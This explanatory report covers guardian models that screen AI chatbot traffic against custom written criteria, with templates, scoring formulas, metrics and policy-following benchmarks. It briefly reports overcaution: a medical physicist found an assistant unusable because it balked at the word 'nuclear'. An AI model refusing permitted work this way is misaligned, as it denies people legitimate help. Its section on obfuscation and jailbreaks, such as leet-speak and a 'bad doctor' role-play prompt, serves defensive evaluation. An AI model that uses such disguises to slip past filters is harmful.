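# Custom risk criteria for guardian models and how they cope with disguised requests

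## What is a guardian model, and what does it mean to give it your own risk criterion?

A guardian model (also guardrail model or guard model) is a language model that judges messages to or from another AI system against a stated rule. A company might use one to catch requests for help with fraud sent to its chatbot, and use the same model to catch insults in the chatbot's replies. Early guardian models came with a fixed list of harms. Many newer ones take the rule as ordinary text, which the operator (whoever runs the system) supplies with the message. This rule is called a custom criterion. A built-in criterion, such as "harm" or "profanity", is one that the developer trained into the model. Several criteria that apply together, sometimes with exceptions and conditions, make up a policy.

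Custom criteria are attractive because an operator who dislikes the results can rewrite a sentence instead of retraining a model. Unlike fixed lists, though, they leave some doubt about whether the model is applying the rule it was given, since it can accept any sentence as its rule and still judge by what it learned in training.

### Where it sits, what it reads, what it returns

A guardian model can screen a user's message before the main model receives it, the main model's reply before the user receives it, or both. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's guardian model of that name, treats screening messages and screening replies as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. In its example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question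 is safe, but the reply falls under criminal planning. A guardian model usually needs to see the request to judge the reply fairly, so the operator passes both.

IBM's documentation for its Granite Guardian models also describes using them to judge the latest turn of a longer conversation and to check an AI agent's steps, for instance whether the agent called a software tool with arguments that the tool does not have. The same kind of model can screen forum posts, where no chatbot is involved.

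In each case the input contains the criterion, the text to judge, any context, and instructions for formatting the answer. The output is a verdict, usually yes or no, where "yes" means that the text meets the criterion. Llama Guard instead answers "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the categories that the text violates. Some models write out their reasoning before the verdict. Most guardian models also give a risk score between 0 and 1, computed from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system flags a message. The operator decides separately how to handle flagged messages, and might refuse the request, pass it to a human reviewer, hand it to a more restricted model or only log it.

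### Fixed categories and custom criteria

Llama Guard's built-in list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Defining categories like these involves value judgments. For example, *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes Google's guardian model of the same name, gives a definition of violence that includes killing animals but exempts standard hunting, food processing and cultural practices. This definition is reasonable for a general chatbot, but the owner of an animal-welfare forum or a site for small children might well want a different one.

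Two operators sometimes need opposite verdicts on the same message, which a fixed category such as "cheating" can't give them. A forum for an online game may forbid talk of cheating, a case that OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives as a typical use of a custom policy. If its criterion is "The post discusses ways to cheat in the game", the right verdict on the message "Here is how to get unlimited coins without paying" is yes. An archive of cheat codes for old single-player games collects such posts, so its criterion might be "The post is about something other than cheat codes", and the right verdict on the same message would be no.

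*Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on a guardian model from the French company Mistral AI, makes the same point with a higher-stakes example. Content that suits a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental health support platform, yet most guardian models give it the same label in both places. A second reason to give up on one universal list, according to the report, is that public safety datasets categorize harm so differently that no single scheme fits them all.

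A custom criterion can also be narrower than any category a vendor is likely to offer. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes a filter, built in about an hour, that flags requests to undress or sexualise real people in existing photographs but not requests for new pictures of fictional characters. Willner, who co-founded a company that sells such filters, says he had not tested this one on a second set of examples, where he expected somewhat lower accuracy.

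Classifiers trained the older way, on tens of thousands of good labelled examples, can still outperform OpenAI's own policy-reading models, OpenAI reports. IBM permits custom definitions in Granite Guardian but warns that they require testing.

### From fixed lists to written rules

Before 2023 an operator would typically use a hosted classifier such as Google's Perspective API or OpenAI's Moderation API. The makers of such a classifier label thousands of examples under a policy and train it to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI points out, the classifier is never given the policy itself, and changing the policy means retraining. Inan and colleagues objected in December 2023 that each available tool enforced one fixed policy. Their Llama Guard took its list of categories as part of the input, so an operator could replace the list. Meta also published the model's weights, so an operator could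 run it privately or train it further. ShieldGemma followed in July 2024 with a separate written policy and a separate probability for each type of harm, so an operator could be strict about harassment and relaxed about swearing. (Inan and colleagues had already noted that one could read such a score off Llama Guard.) ShieldGemma came in three sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which let operators trade accuracy against speed and cost. At the end of that year, *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) presented IBM's family of models, whose input has an explicit slot for risk definitions that were not in the training data. Its built-in criteria go beyond harm to cover jailbreaking and whether an answer is supported by the documents behind it.

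OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reasons in writing through the operator's policy before it gives a verdict. An operator can read the reasoning and find the phrase in the policy that led to a bad decision. This reasoning takes time and computing power, and OpenAI says that in its own systems it often runs small, fast classifiers first to select what should get the slower check. By contrast, Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) presents a model of 3 billion parameters that fits on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card, takes the policy as one plain question about a text or an image, and answers with one word.

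In autumn 2026, even smaller models appeared, called "decision models", which score a predefined set of answers and write no text. According to Cadena 3's *Musubi lanza un modelo de decisión AI para moderación de contenido*, TypeSafe AI made the idea popular with a model called Jev, and OpenAI and Amazon soon followed. On 6 October, Musubi released PolicyLM-1.7B, which applies a written policy in under 50 milliseconds. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, explain that live chat had relied on fixed classifiers because generative models needed seconds per check, and that operators can now enforce custom rules there too. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* lists two modes for an earlier, smaller PolicyLM: one uses a fixed list of harms, and the other uses categories and short rules that the operator types in. Later in October,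 Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announced a model that answers many policy questions about one message in a single pass, at roughly constant cost. Zentropi, which is Willner's company, had released its first policy-reading model almost two years earlier, so the technique is older than the label. The companies that make these models supplied the speed and cost figures in this paragraph.

### Disguised writing

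Obfuscation means changing a text's surface form, or how it is written, without changing what it asks, so that a filter is less likely to recognise it. One familiar kind is leet-speak, in which writers replace letters with digits or symbols that look like them. "Fresh bread is ready at seven" becomes "Fr35h br34d 15 r34dy 47 53v3n", which means the same to a reader who knows leet-speak. Encoding a text changes its surface form more drastically, so that it no longer looks like words.

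Obfuscation can overlap with jailbreaking, the attempt to manipulate an AI system into producing something it should not, but either can occur without the other. IBM's sample jailbreak, which asks the chatbot to play a bad doctor who makes mean comments, is written in ordinary English. The sentence about bread is obfuscated but doesn't try to manipulate anyone. People also write leet-speak for fun in nicknames and game chats, so an operator who treats unusual spelling as proof of bad intent will block many innocent messages.

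### How to measure a guardian model

A guardian model can miss a harmful message or flag a harmless one. Ponak and colleagues retell a well-known early case of the second error, in which residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for the internet service AOL in 1996 because a profanity filter matched four letters inside the town's name. Language models still make this kind of error. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026) reports that models trained on human feedback, when used as classifiers, tend to flag harmless content that superficially resembles harmful content. The Decoder, in *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, mentions a medical physicist who called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unusable because his work so often involves the word "nuclear".

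Suppose an operator tests a guardian model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages and tries three thresholds. The counts are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged (of 100) | Harmless messages flagged (of 100) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful messages that the system flags, 80% at the middle threshold. Many papers call it recall or the true positive rate. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless messages that the system flags, here 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: of 90 flagged messages 80 were harmful, which gives 0.89. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number:

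F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

At the middle threshold, F1 is 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80), or about 0.84. F1 reaches 1 only when precision and recall are both 1, and it drops sharply when either is low.

Precision and F1 depend on how common harmful messages are. If the same model, at the same threshold, is given 10,000 messages of which only 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 of them but now flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision falls from 0.89 to about 0.07, and F1 falls to about 0.14. The detection rate and the false alarm rate stay the same as long as the messages are of the same kind, so they carry over better from a test to a working system.

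These measures each describe a single threshold, while AUC, the area under the curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. Joining the three points in the table to the two corners (flag nothing, flag everything) with straight lines gives an area of about 0.91. More intuitively, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

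AUC is convenient for comparing models, but an operator has to run the system at a specific threshold. Padhi and colleagues therefore also report detection rates at fixed false alarm rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Their comparison also shows that relying on a single figure can mislead. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had the highest precision of the nine models, 0.89, but a detection rate of only 0.26. The testers had given it the criterion "dangerous content" while counting every kind of harm as a hit, so some of those misses may be due to the criterion rather than the model.

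### Three things to find out

For an operator who writes a custom criterion, the most basic question is whether it changes the verdict or the model still judges by the harms it was trained on. Practitioners do not regard this as settled. *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026), from ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools, announces a workshop on 27 October where participants will run their own rules and examples through several open models. The second question is whether a correct verdict survives disguise, so that a request flagged in plain spelling is still flagged in leet-speak. The third is whether the model leaves harmless text unflagged, including the baker's leet-speak. Without that, a high detection rate on disguised requests means little, since a filter that flagged every word containing a digit would score very well.

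## How does a written criterion become a verdict?

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each step they compute a probability for every token in their vocabulary. To get a verdict from a guardian model, software pastes the operator's criterion and the message into a fixed form that ends with a question or an instruction to answer. The model then computes how likely "yes" is as the answer compared with "no". No separate component looks up the rule or searches the message for keywords, so the operator can influence the verdict through the text of the form and through what the software does with the probabilities afterwards.

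### The Granite Guardian template

IBM's first Granite Guardian models use a form that Padhi and colleagues call a safety instruction template. It has four parts:

1. The opening sentence gives the model the role of "a safety agent" and names the message to judge, the user's or the assistant's.
2. The message follows, between a marker that opens the turn and a marker that closes it. If the assistant's reply is on trial, the software includes the user's message too, and it adds any source documents that the reply should agree with.
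3. The risk definition comes next, between its own pair of markers.
4. The form closes with a question, "Is the user message harmful based on the risk definition", and an instruction to answer only Yes or No.

The markers matter because the model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, and a message can contain sentences that look like instructions. The separation is imperfect, and IBM warns that adversarial attacks can still produce unexpected output.

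Padhi and colleagues put every training example into this form and trained the model to reply with the correct Yes or No. Because the model was trained on only one form of question, IBM tells operators to keep strictly to the template. The team started from the chat version of IBM's Granite 3.0 models, which worked better than the base version. They suspect that earlier safety training had taught the chat version to separate desirable from undesirable text. If they are right, Granite Guardian started with a general concept of harm, which may affect its verdicts on criteria unrelated to harm.

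The template could make this worse, because the word "harmful" appears in its first and last parts whatever the definition is. That is fine if the definition is about violence. But if the operator's definition is "The message mentions a competitor's product", the model has to decide whether the message is harmful according to a definition that isn't about harm. It could reasonably answer no even when the message meets the definition.

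### Replacing the built-in definition

IBM's documentation for version 3.3 shows how an operator fills the definition slot. In the configuration that accompanies each message, the operator can enter the name of a built-in criterion, such as "jailbreak", in the `criteria_id` field, and the software looks up its definition. The operator can instead write a sentence in the `custom_criteria` field, which the software uses as the definition.

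In IBM's example, the custom criterion begins "User message contains personal information or sensitive personal information". The verdict is yes for the message "Hi, you can use my SSN : 123-1234-1245", where SSN means a US Social Security number.

IBM ran this example with written reasoning switched on, and the model produced six paragraphs about a seven-word message. The paragraphs restate the criterion, include an attempt to "brainstorm new ideas" about identity theft, and conclude that there is no ambiguity. They omit the fact that a real Social Security number has nine digits, while this one has eleven. The verdict is still defensible because the criterion didn't require the number to be genuine, and an operator who cares about that would have to add it to the criterion. The criterion also doesn't cover what a criminal might do with the number, so the remarks on identity theft show that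 the model was applying a general idea of risk alongside the rule.

IBM released Granite Guardian 4.1 in April 2026. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the model card (a developer's description of a model, its uses and its test results), sets out a new template. The conversation now comes first, in its ordinary form, and the software adds a "guardian block" as a final user message. The block contains an instruction on whether to reason in writing, then the criterion under its own heading, then a fixed rule for answering yes or no. The model puts its answer between score tags.

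The prompt template now calls the model a "judge agent" instead of a "safety agent" and asks it to decide whether the text "meets the given judging criteria". The template no longer uses the word "harmful", which suits criteria unrelated to harm, such as IBM's example "The response contains no more than 3 sentences". The built-in criteria have also become plain text that the operator's software pastes into the template. They are fairly long and contain exclusions. The definition of profanity typically leaves out slurs against particular groups, and the definition of unethical behaviour leaves out physical violence. A custom criterion now goes through the same steps as a built-in one, but the model was trained on the built-in ones.

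The new template's fixed answering rule fits user messages less well because it refers to the last assistant's text. IBM keeps this rule even when it repeats the Social Security example, where the text to judge comes from the user, and the verdict is still yes. Mellea's *Safety Guardrails*, a guide to the safety checks in an open-source Python library, uses a different answering rule for user messages. The library runs these checks with small add-ons to a general Granite 4.1 model. In the guide's example, the same criterion about personal information gives a score of 0.9820 for a message containing an email address and a phone number. Both approaches handled an easy case, but an operator who screens requests should make sure that the template refers to the right message.

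### From probabilities to a risk score

In the 2024 design, the first token that the model generates is the verdict. A model that is torn between the two answers and a model that is certain can both generate "No", so Padhi and colleagues also compute a risk score from the probabilities behind that token. They take the 20 most likely tokens, add up the probabilities of all variants of "yes" (such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES"), do the same for "no", and divide:

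risk score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The formula in their paper is a softmax over the logarithms of the two sums. A softmax raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the total. Raising *e* to the power of a logarithm gives back the original number, so the formula equals the fraction above.

Suppose the variants of "yes" have a total probability of 0.35, the variants of "no" 0.60, and other tokens the remaining 0.05. The risk score is 0.35 / 0.95, or about 0.37. The system flags the message at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

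The generated word and the score can give different verdicts. If "No" has a probability of 0.40, "Yes" 0.35 and "yes" 0.15, the most likely token is "No", but the score is 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.56. Such cases are probably rare, since training pushes the model towards one spelling, but an operator should decide whether the system acts on the word or the score. The matching rule also accepts any token that contains "yes" or "no" after conversion to lower case, so "not" and "unknown" would count towards "no".

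Dividing by the total hides how much probability went to neither answer. A model that gives "yes" 0.007 and "no" 0.012 also produces a score of 0.37, although about 98% of its probability went elsewhere. That would suggest a fault in the form, such as a missing closing question. Operators can catch this by logging the two sums as well as the score.

The 2024 formula does not measure how serious a risk is. A mild but unmistakable swear word can score 0.99 under a profanity criterion, while a vague hint at something terrible can score 0.4 under a violence criterion. Harkar, in *What is Granite Guardian?*, an explainer on IBM's website, nevertheless describes the score as indicating the "seriousness or likelihood" of a risk. She suggests treating scores up to 0.3 as safe, reviewing those from 0.4 to 0.7, and flagging or restricting those from 0.8 upwards, which leaves gaps between 0.3 and 0.4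 and between 0.7 and 0.8. An operator can take a score of 0.37 to mean that 37% of such messages meet the criterion only after confirming this on labelled examples.

Since version 3.3, the model's output has included tags before the verdict. Software that applies the 2024 formula to the first generated token would therefore use the wrong probabilities. The software has to find the "yes" or "no" inside the score tags and use the probabilities at that position. IBM's sample code for version 3.3 requests the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but the examples print only the "yes" or "no". The Mellea library returns a number directly.

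### Thinking and non-thinking modes

Granite Guardian 3.3 and 4.1 each have two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes its reasoning between tags and then gives the score. In non-thinking mode, it answers immediately. IBM recommends thinking mode for operators who want a readable justification and non-thinking mode for those who need a quick answer.

In tests of version 4.1 by its developer, IBM Research, the reasoning mostly didn't improve the verdicts. On a test of checkable instructions, such as putting the whole response in quotation marks, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases) was 0.844 without reasoning and 0.827 with it. On tests of whether an answer agreed with its source documents, the scores were 0.760 without reasoning and 0.764 with it. These gaps are small, so an operator has little reason to pay for the extra tokens on accuracy grounds.

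IBM cautions that the model's explanation may not be "faithful", meaning that it may not reflect what produced the verdict. An operator can still use it to find an ambiguous phrase in a criterion, provided they then test the rewritten phrase.

Thinking mode probably also makes the risk score less useful. In IBM's Social Security example, the trace ends with a statement that the score is yes. After such a statement, the probability of "yes" will be close to 1, even if the case looked doubtful at the start. If most scores end up near 0 or 1 in this way, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 will change few verdicts.

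### Three other designs

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, describes a model that always reasons before it answers. The operator puts the policy in the system message, the part of the input for standing instructions, and the text to judge in the user message. OpenAI recommends writing the policy as a structured document rather than a single sentence, with instructions for answering, definitions, descriptions of what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short examples near the boundary. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and asks operators to state which rule wins if two conflict. Early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens is the best length, though the model gives reasonable results with policies of around 10,000 tokens. Operators can include several policies in one input, though this slightly reduces accuracy.

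The operator also chooses how much gpt-oss-safeguard reasons (low, medium or high effort) and what it returns. The answer can be a 0 or 1, the label of the broken rule, or a short record with rule numbers and a rationale. This makes it the most informative of these designs, but it is slower and more expensive to run than a traditional classifier. It also lacks a convenient threshold to adjust. The sample record includes a confidence field, but its value is a word such as "high" that the model generates as text, so an operator who wants stricter verdicts has to rewrite the policy.

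Mistral AI's Shieldstral goes furthest in the other direction. *Shieldstral* describes an input with a fixed system message and three labelled fields: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a yes/no question, and the document to judge. The model computes a raw score *z* for only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and turns them into one number:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

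This is the same kind of fraction as IBM's, but without collecting variants. If the raw score for "no" is 0.54 higher than the one for "yes", the result is again 0.37. The default threshold is 0.5. Because the model stops after one token, it needs much less compute than a model that writes a long trace first. But it gives no explanation, so when a verdict is wrong, the operator sees only a number and has to guess which words in the question caused it.

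Shieldstral's instruction field gives operators an unusual way to adjust strictness. During training, Mistral's developers paired datasets of jailbreak attempts with strict instructions and datasets about reply quality with lenient ones, so an operator can ask in words for borderline cases to count as violations. This is similar to lowering the threshold, but nobody can know in advance how far a word like "strict" will move the scores.

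*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) lets the operator send a list of active categories and a threshold with every request, so one running model can serve both a bank worried about fraudulent advice and a creative-writing site that doesn't want political content flagged. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the software computes the probability of "unsafe" from the first token, using the same fraction as Shieldstral. Wang and Li report that 95% of responses arrive within 274.6 milliseconds, after they compressed a model of 14 billion parameters to a size they give as 3.3 billion. Like Shieldstral, OpenGuardrails gives no reasons for its verdicts. The operator also chooses among categories instead of writing a rule, so the operator of the cheat-code archive from the previous section would have no obvious category to choose.

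The names of the settings can mislead. Wang and Li describe *high sensitivity* as acting on weaker signals, which requires a low threshold. But their three presets are named after the threshold, with "low" at 0.3, "medium" at 0.5 and "high" at 0.7. On that reading, an operator who picks "high" to catch more would catch less.

Wang and Li also argue that the threshold gives their model an advantage over Qwen3Guard, another guardian model. Qwen3Guard marks some texts as controversial, and the operator must treat either all of these as safe or all as unsafe. They say Qwen3Guard's token probabilities can't support a threshold because it writes its verdict as structured text. This seems too strong, since software could read the probabilities at the point where the label appears, as it must for recent versions of Granite Guardian.

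### Polarity

A "yes" from Granite Guardian means only that the text meets the criterion, so whether it indicates a problem depends on how the operator worded the criterion. According to *GraniteGuardian*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for a wrapper around the 4.1 model, the wrapper treats every "yes" as a violation, so operators should word their criteria as violations.

The meaning of a "yes" verdict is easy to get wrong, because people often write rules as descriptions of good behaviour. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* page offers "All lines must start with a capital letter" as a custom criterion. IBM's model card applies a nearly identical one to a four-line poem about the ocean whose last line begins with a small "a". The model correctly answers "no", but a filter that flags every "yes" would let this poem through and flag every properly capitalised one. A test of the model's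 accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model has made no mistake.

The operator can have the software flag "no" instead, or reverse the criterion to "At least one line starts with a lower-case letter". Rules with several parts need more care. The opposite of "The reply is polite and names no competitor" is "The reply is rude *or* names a competitor". An operator who keeps the "and" will catch only replies that are rude and also name a competitor.

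Reversing a criterion so that it describes good behaviour also reverses the effect of changing the threshold. If the software flags replies that score below 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes the filter more lenient, whereas the same change would make an ordinary filter stricter.

Verdict conventions differ even within a single product. In the Mellea library, the function that checks a policy returns "Yes" if the text complies, while the function that checks facts returns "yes" if the text is wrong. Mellea's guide describes the second convention as easy to misread. OpenAI's general template for gpt-oss-safeguard uses 1 for a violation, but its ready-made policy on dangerous content for teenagers uses "VALID" for text that is allowed. Mistral's developers trained Shieldstral on questions phrased in both directions, at least for images. About 30% of the question wordings they generated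 were inverse, such as "Is this image safe from violence?" They call the model's output a safety score, although a high value means unsafe content for a question like "Does this content promote violence?"

The operator can easily detect a polarity error by running one message that plainly breaks the rule and one that plainly doesn't, and seeing which the system flags.

### Wording and threshold

The wording of a criterion determines what the model checks for, and the threshold determines how high the model's score must be before the system acts. Operators sometimes adjust one when they need to adjust the other.

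| Message | Score for "The message contains personal information" | Score for "The message contains health information about someone other than the sender" |
|---|---|---|
| "My number is 555-0134" | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| "My neighbour Tom has diabetes" | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| "The town hall is at 12 High Street" | 0.37 | 0.02 |

With the first wording and a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the phone number and the neighbour. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds the town hall. The operator of a medical forum might want to flag the neighbour but not the phone number, but no threshold can do this because the phone number has the higher score. The operator needs a new wording to change how the messages rank, since the threshold only sets the cut-off. The second wording separates the neighbour from the other two at almost any threshold.

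Once the wording is right, the threshold determines how many false alarms the operator accepts in return for more detections. Padhi and colleagues found that the larger of the first two Granite Guardian models, with 8 billion parameters, detected 68% of the harmful cases in their combined harm tests at a false alarm rate of about 10%. Any rewording of the criterion can shift all the scores, so the threshold then needs to be rechecked on labelled examples.

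Scores close to 0.5 are a good place to look for such examples. Padhi and colleagues used an early version of their model to pick 1,000 cases in which its scores for "yes" and "no" were nearly equal. Human annotators labeled these cases, and the labels went into further training. An operator can send similar cases to a reviewer.

Scores also help explain individual misses. If a message the model should have flagged scored 0.45, a slightly lower threshold would have caught it. If it scored 0.02, a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag a lot of harmless text. In that case, either the criterion's wording doesn't cover the message or the model isn't applying it.

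## Do guardian models follow a criterion that differs from their training?

The better guardian models for text usually follow a single, plainly worded criterion, even an unfamiliar one. They do much worse when a policy contains many rules that modify one another, and several guardian models for images barely react to the policy. Ordinary accuracy tests don't show these differences, because a model can reach a correct verdict from its training without following the policy.

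If the criterion is "The message asks for help with fraud", a model can answer yes to such a message either by applying the criterion or by recognising the kind of message that its training examples labelled harmful. These two explanations predict different answers only where the criterion and the training disagree. The game-cheating example from the first section is such a case, because the correct answer for the post about unlimited coins is yes under the forum's criterion and no under the archive's. A model that applies the criterion gets both right, while a model that judges the post the same way whatever the criterion gets one wrong.

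Testers can therefore show a model the same item under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and give credit only when both verdicts are right. A model that ignores the policy scores 0%, although half of its individual verdicts are correct. Tossing a coin for each verdict would score 25%.

### The same image under opposing policies

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 cases made from 265 images. For 262 of those images, the correct verdict is "block" in some cases and "pass" in others. For example, a policy for medical education permits some nudity that a family-safe policy blocks. Each case gives the model seven policies, one for each risk category (violence, privacy, regulated goods and so on), and the correct verdict is "block" if the image breaks any of them.

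To produce the correct labels, three vision-language models recorded simple facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. A program then applied the policy's rules to the majority answer on each fact. People who attempted the task without seeing the labels got 88% to 90% of the cases right.

The policy shift score covers every pair of cases that share an image and a risk category but need different verdicts. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right.

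| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (3B) | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2 (4B) | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The three specialised guardian models at the top scored far below random guessing. A model can score that low only if it mostly repeats its answer when the policy changes, but this doesn't show that it applies a consistent standard of harm. GuardReasoner-VL's F1 was 59.2, while a filter that blocked everything would score about 67, because about half the cases should be blocked. With an accuracy of 52.2%, the model was closer to blocking indiscriminately than to judging images by its own standard. Llama Guard 4 seems to have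 let most images through instead.

General-purpose models did better, and larger ones scored higher. Qwen2.5-VL's policy shift score rose from 4.8 at 7 billion parameters to 27.4 at 72 billion. Written reasoning raised the score of another general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds. PolicyShiftGuard, which Song and colleagues trained for this task, had the highest score, but its accuracy dropped from 86.3% on the kinds of policy it was trained on to 69.9% on policies it had not seen.

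*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The most permissive policy allows every image, and the strictest forbids 59% of them, including even a couple embracing. Llama Guard was 100% accurate under the permissive policy but had an F1 of 0 under the strictest, so it caught none of the forbidden images. GLM-4V-9B, a general model, was 0% accurate under the permissive policy and had an F1 of 73.4 under the strictest, where a filter that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 74. Testing with only one of these policies could therefore have made either model look excellent.

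Piao and colleagues conclude that models do well under conventional policies and badly under counterintuitive ones. Their figures support this only in part, because F1 also falls when few images break a policy, whether or not the policy is counterintuitive. One of their examples is clearer evidence. The guardian model QwenGuard received a policy that explicitly allowed historical and educational displays of weapons, and a photograph of an old revolver in what looks like a museum. It marked the image as unsafe on the grounds that firearms violated the policy.

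### Near-miss criteria and a rule unrelated to safety

For text, *Shieldstral* describes a reversed version of the paired test, which keeps the criterion fixed and changes the text. A language model rewrites a harmless sentence twice, once to meet the criterion and once to fit a neighbouring category. If the criterion is about deliberate physical harm, for instance, the neighbouring text might describe a kidnapping. Both texts are harmful but only the first meets the criterion, so a model that reacts to harm in general will answer one of them wrongly.

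Mistral's developers designed the 52 narrowest categories of this test separately from the 73 in their training data, giving them different names and boundaries. They also used different language models to write the final test. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had 94.1%.

Those scores are good, but the baseline is also high. On a smaller validation set of the same design, Shieldstral's base model never answered yes and was right 37.8% of the time, so the correct answer was yes for about 62% of the examples. A model that always answered yes would have had an F1 of about 77% on that set. Every criterion in the test also describes a harm, so a model could do well by sorting harms into categories, even if it couldn't follow a policy that allows something its training taught it to flag.

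In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that has little to do with harm, Wikipedia's policy on vandalism. Of 100 edits from a public collection, half of them vandalism, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b judged 90 correctly. The general model OpenAI made it from, gpt-oss-20b, judged 86 correctly, a difference that could easily be chance. Both models' training data probably included Wikipedia's policy, which is public and well known. Still, the result shows that a guardian model can apply a criterion covering things that no list of harms would, such as a redundant sentence about chess pawns.

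### Policies with many rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of policy-following in text. It contains 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot in ten domains, including privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation has three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies with 61,699 distinct rules. The guardian model has to name every rule the chatbot broke, and its answer is an exact match only if the list is complete and includes no other rules.

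In one conversation, the founder of a smart-home company asks how to store customers' voice recordings without asking for consent each time. The chatbot keeps recommending a lawyer but also supplies a database design and code.

- **Level 0** has independent rules, 16 on average. For the smart-home conversation there are 17, of which the chatbot broke six. Eight of the others are distractors, such as a ban on explaining how to collect recordings from public websites. They suit the topic, but nothing in the conversation breaks them.
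- **Level 1** adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total. An exception can excuse something that another rule forbids, and a condition can forbid something that would otherwise be fine. In another privacy case, a user's deadline triggers an exception that waives the basic rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop until lawyers approve. The chatbot doesn't, so it breaks the exception instead.
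- **Level 2** rewrites the policy in the terms of an invented framework, with about 33 rules. The model has to learn the made-up concepts from the policy itself, and familiar categories of harm are of little use.

The table gives the percentage of exact matches. In the upper rows the model read the whole policy at once. In the lower rows it judged one rule at a time, and software assembled the list.

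| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole policy* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| *One rule at a time* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
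| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first overall on a score that credits near matches as well as exact ones, although Claude Opus 4.7 had more exact matches at levels 0 and 2.

Judging one rule at a time greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's guardian models at level 1, with the larger one rising from 2.0% to 42.3%. Part of the gain came from the testers, who organised the relevant parts of the policy in advance so that the model didn't have to find the exceptions to each rule. GPT-5.5 needed this help less, and judging one rule at a time lowered its score at level 0. The method also requires around 29 checks per conversation at level 1 instead of one. An operator with a short list of independent rules can run each as its own criterion, but an operator whose rules have exceptions must work out which exceptions belong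 with which rule.

More reasoning helped mainly with the harder policies. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high improved its lenient score by 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 at level 2, but very little at level 0. IBM's tests used much simpler criteria, which may explain why IBM saw almost no benefit from Granite Guardian's thinking mode.

Some of the misses may be due to wrong labels. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, three of them voted on each label, and human experts reviewed a random sample. The experts agreed with the models over 90% of the time, but a single wrong label makes a perfect answer count as a miss. The team didn't have people attempt the task, so nobody knows how close to 100% a careful human moderator would score.

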